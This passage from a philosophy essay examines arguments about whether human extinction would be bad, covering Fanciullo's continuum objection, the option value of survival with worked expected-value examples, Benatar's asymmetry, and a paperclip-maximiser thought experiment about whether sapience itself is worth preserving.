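Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue instead from what we owe to people in the past. They think that letting humanity end would wrong the people who made grave sacrifices for future generations, because only the existence of future people with lives worth living can make those sacrifices worthwhile. This would presumably apply to a soldier who died for his grandchildren's freedom, but his grandchildren have already enjoyed that freedom, and it is hard to know how many more generations must follow for his sacrifice to be worthwhile.

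### Fanciullo's continuum

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that views like these run into trouble because they add some further value to the welfare of future people. He calls them *additional value views* and compares them with the simpler view that only the future lives count. Consider three ways for humanity to continue for ever:

- Every life is miserable.
- Every life is just barely not worth living.
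- Every life is just barely worth living.

Fanciullo thinks extinction would be better than the first future. He expects defenders of additional values to agree, since Frick wants humanity to flourish and not to "grimly soldier on". He assumes they would also prefer extinction to the second future, where every life is barely not worth living, and prefer the third, where every life is barely worth living, to extinction. If we change the lives in the third future one at a time until it becomes the second, continuing must at some point stop being better than extinction. On the simple view, this happens when the good and bad lives balance.

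On additional value views, the change has to happen somewhere too. If it happens just after the point of balance, Fanciullo argues, humanity's supposedly great final value amounts to no more than the difference between one slightly good life and one slightly bad one. If it happens further along, defenders of these views have to say where, and he thinks any answer would be arbitrary.

To see what he means, suppose there are a million lives, each worth +1 or −1, and that humanity's existence adds 1,000. Continuing is better than extinction until bad lives outnumber good ones by 1,000 (500,500 to 499,500), when the total reaches zero. But nobody can explain why the bonus should be 1,000 and not 900 or 5,000.

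A defender could say that sometimes neither option is better, and the two aren't exactly equal either. Einstein and Bach may be like this, since neither seems to have been the greater genius, and one more paper from Einstein wouldn't have changed that. Fanciullo answers that there must still be a first point at which extinction becomes definitely better, and that this point will be just as arbitrary.

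The charge of arbitrariness seems weak, because it applies to almost any choice between different kinds of good. The city can't say exactly how many hospital beds its cathedral is worth, but this doesn't show that cathedrals have no value. A worse problem is that, in the example, the bonus makes up for there being nearly a thousand more bad lives than good ones. Somebody living one of the bad lives could fairly ask why she should have to, just so that humanity can go on existing.

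Frick could avoid this by saying that humanity's value counts only when its members' lives are good enough on the whole. Fanciullo thinks this value would then hardly count. But he considers only whether continuing is better than extinction. People more often need to know *how much* they should give up to prevent extinction, and a large value could greatly affect the answer even if it vanished in bad futures. It would be strange, though, for so large a value to vanish because one life in a million got slightly worse.

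### Surviving to find out what matters

Someone who can't decide between these views might still want humanity to survive so that somebody eventually can. In his 2013 article, Bostrom argues that if we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, there is great *option value* (the value of being able to decide later) in keeping our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. For example, a woman who isn't sure whether she wants to keep her grandmother's piano shouldn't destroy it before she decides.

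This argument also explains why sapience should survive and not just feeling, since mice can feel but can't investigate what matters. It fits Wiley's conditional claim too, because a person can want to keep the question of purpose open without believing that a purpose exists.

But keeping the question open has risks. Here is an invented example. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that humanity's future will be good, with a value of +10, and a 0.4 chance that it will be bad, with a value of −20. Extinction counts as 0. (That is itself a judgement about an empty universe, but the sum needs some starting point.) The average value of surviving is

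0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = 6 − 8 = −2,

which is worse than extinction. Now suppose that survivors would see what was wrong with half of the bad futures and prevent them, if only by bringing things to a peaceful end, so that those futures count as 0 too. The average becomes

0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × (−20) = 6 − 4 = +2.

So the same odds can favour either answer, depending on what the survivors are able to do. If they prevent a share *q* of the bad futures, surviving is better than extinction when

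6 − 8(1 − *q*) > 0,

which means that *q* has to be more than a quarter. If they could turn bad futures into good ones instead of merely stopping them, a sixth would be enough.

The option value of survival depends on how much the survivors can do in the *bad* futures. If everybody in the good futures could reconsider and change course, but nobody in the bad futures could, *q* would be zero and the average would still be −2. This is a fairly plausible way for a future to go bad. Under a permanent tyranny, for example, the people who suffer can't change anything and the people in charge don't want to. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, concludes that the option value of survival is neither clearly positive nor large.

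Survivors might also use the option badly. Suppose they prevent half of the bad futures but mistakenly end a share *r* of the good ones. The average is then 6(1 − *r*) − 4, which falls below zero if *r* is more than a third.

The argument from ignorance therefore supports not only survival but also having people who can ask what matters, are willing to change their minds, and have enough power to act on what they find. It may also count against some ways of surviving. People who had spread to thousands of stars would be very hard to kill off, but would also find it hard to agree to stop, or even to slow down.

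It also doesn't support surviving forever. Once people found out what matters, they would no longer need to survive in order to find out. Any reason to keep surviving would have to come from what they had discovered, which might be that they should not survive.

### Goals that survival doesn't serve

The South African philosopher David Benatar thinks he has already made that discovery. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because pain and pleasure differ in what their absence means:

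| | If someone exists | If she never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Its absence is good, even though nobody enjoys it |
| Pleasure | Good | Its absence isn't bad, because nobody misses it |

Benatar argues that existing has an advantage and a disadvantage, while never existing has no disadvantage. He infers that it would be better if there were no more people.

The right-hand column seems to use two standards. If we judge by how things are for the person, there is no person, so the absence of pain isn't good for her and the absence of pleasure isn't bad for her. If we judge from where we are now, we can be glad about the missing pain but also sorry about the missing pleasure.

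Benatar defends his asymmetry by arguing that it explains what people already think. Most people believe it would be wrong to create a child who would suffer terribly, but that nobody has a duty to create a happy one. People are sad about suffering in distant countries, but they don't grieve for happy Martians who never existed. These are good observations, but they have other explanations. For example, duties not to harm may be stronger than duties to benefit. And people who don't grieve for Martians may still be sad to think that there will be no one on Earth.

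Benatar thinks extinction is acceptable only if it happens because people stop having children, not because they are killed. He allows that having some more children might be justified to keep the last generations from suffering too much. He therefore agrees with most people that the process of dying out can be bad, but he doesn't think the resulting absence of people would be.

The goal of ending all suffering is a simpler reason to be indifferent to survival, or to oppose it. *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* describes negative utilitarianism, which puts preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness, and points out that preventing extinction would make us responsible for the suffering of everyone who lives afterwards. It also mentions *s-risks*, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, for which survival is a prerequisite too.

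Unlike the paperclip maximiser's goal, this one is entirely about minds. But an empty universe would fulfil it perfectly, so even a goal about minds needn't require that any exist.

A goal may still need minds as a means. If humanity died out tomorrow, foxes would go on eating rabbits, and nobody would be left to do anything about it. The nineteenth-century German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann thought life was so full of suffering that it would be best to end it everywhere. He didn't know how, so he urged people to develop science and civilisation until somebody found a way. For von Hartmann, survival came first in time, but his final aim was for no minds to exist. So a person can accept "has to come before" in premise 4 and entirely reject "matters more".

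Handfield, in *A good exit*, expects later generations to face a choice of this kind. He thinks the best reasons for prolonging our species are *partial*, meaning they come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may also be impartial reasons, but he is fairly confident that these will eventually favour hastening the end. A couple in the second-to-last generation might then want a child very much and also believe that it would be better, on the whole, for humanity to end.

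### Which minds have to survive

Some of these arguments are about humanity and others are about sapience. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, argues that what we ought to do about extinction often depends on what we mean by "humanity", which depends on what we value about human beings. Bostrom has used the word for all intelligent life that originates on Earth. If a machine built on Earth killed every human being and went on thinking, humanity would have survived by that definition, though most people would say it had not.

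In *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, DataPacRat asks readers to choose between a universe with only a sapient paperclip maximiser and one with no life at all. The choice tests whether sapience is what people want to save. DataPacRat then asks how the maximiser compares with a single bacterium, a population of trilobites, or a population of australopithecines, early relatives of humans.

On the main question, Premise 4 clearly favors the first option, because only that option keeps a sapient mind in existence. The people who replied found the choice much less clear.

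Some chose the maximiser. One liked the idea that the paperclips would be a kind of memorial, since people invented paperclips. Another thought the maximiser would have to solve interesting problems in physics and logistics, and said they would be glad for something to achieve what a descendant of humanity might have achieved. A third argued that the maximiser would do reasonably well on several theories of wellbeing, because it could learn, grow and get what it wanted.

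Others preferred nothing at all to a paperclip maximiser. They worried that it would stop life from arising again on another planet, or take apart things that are better left alone. One commenter thought that the maximiser's life wouldn't be worth living, and compared it to a cow that wants to be eaten. Somebody objected that this was like refusing to buy a friend strawberry ice cream because you prefer chocolate. The commenter answered that it was more like refusing to buy a friend cocaine. Another reply was that the maximiser might be badly frustrated, since it could never manage to turn some parts of reality into paperclips, if such parts exist.

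Others didn't mind either way. One was ready to flip a coin, since they wouldn't be around to see the result. Another said that feeling mattered and abstract thought didn't, and assumed the maximiser would have only abstract thought.

Many of these answers depend on what happens next. One commenter chose nothing over the maximiser if life could arise again naturally, the maximiser if life could arise only through some slip in its workings, and nothing again if life could never arise. This is sensible, but it makes the case a poor test of sapience's value unless those possibilities are ruled out. If no other life will ever appear, and the maximiser feels nothing and will never want anything else, all that is left to judge is its very good reasoning about wire.

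Even those who would still choose the maximiser tend not to choose it for its sapience. A memorial doesn't need sapience, since a statue could be one. Scientific achievement does need it, but the commenter admires the achievement itself. One person who picked the maximiser said that even a small probability of some third outcome could easily change the choice, which is a much weaker claim than that the survival of sapience matters more than other goals. The maximiser also wouldn't satisfy the arguments meant to support premise 4. Frick was concerned with humanity, Jonas wanted somebody who could act responsibly, and Bostrom wanted the question of what matters kept open, whereas the maximiser would protect its own answer for as long as it lasted.

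A defender of premise 4 can say that sapience is necessary for what matters but not enough. She might want to preserve minds that feel, care about each other and wonder what they ought to do. This goal is much more attractive, and the lone maximiser doesn't count against it. But sapience is then a prerequisite again, and she would have no reason to preserve it in a universe where it would only ever serve to make paperclips.
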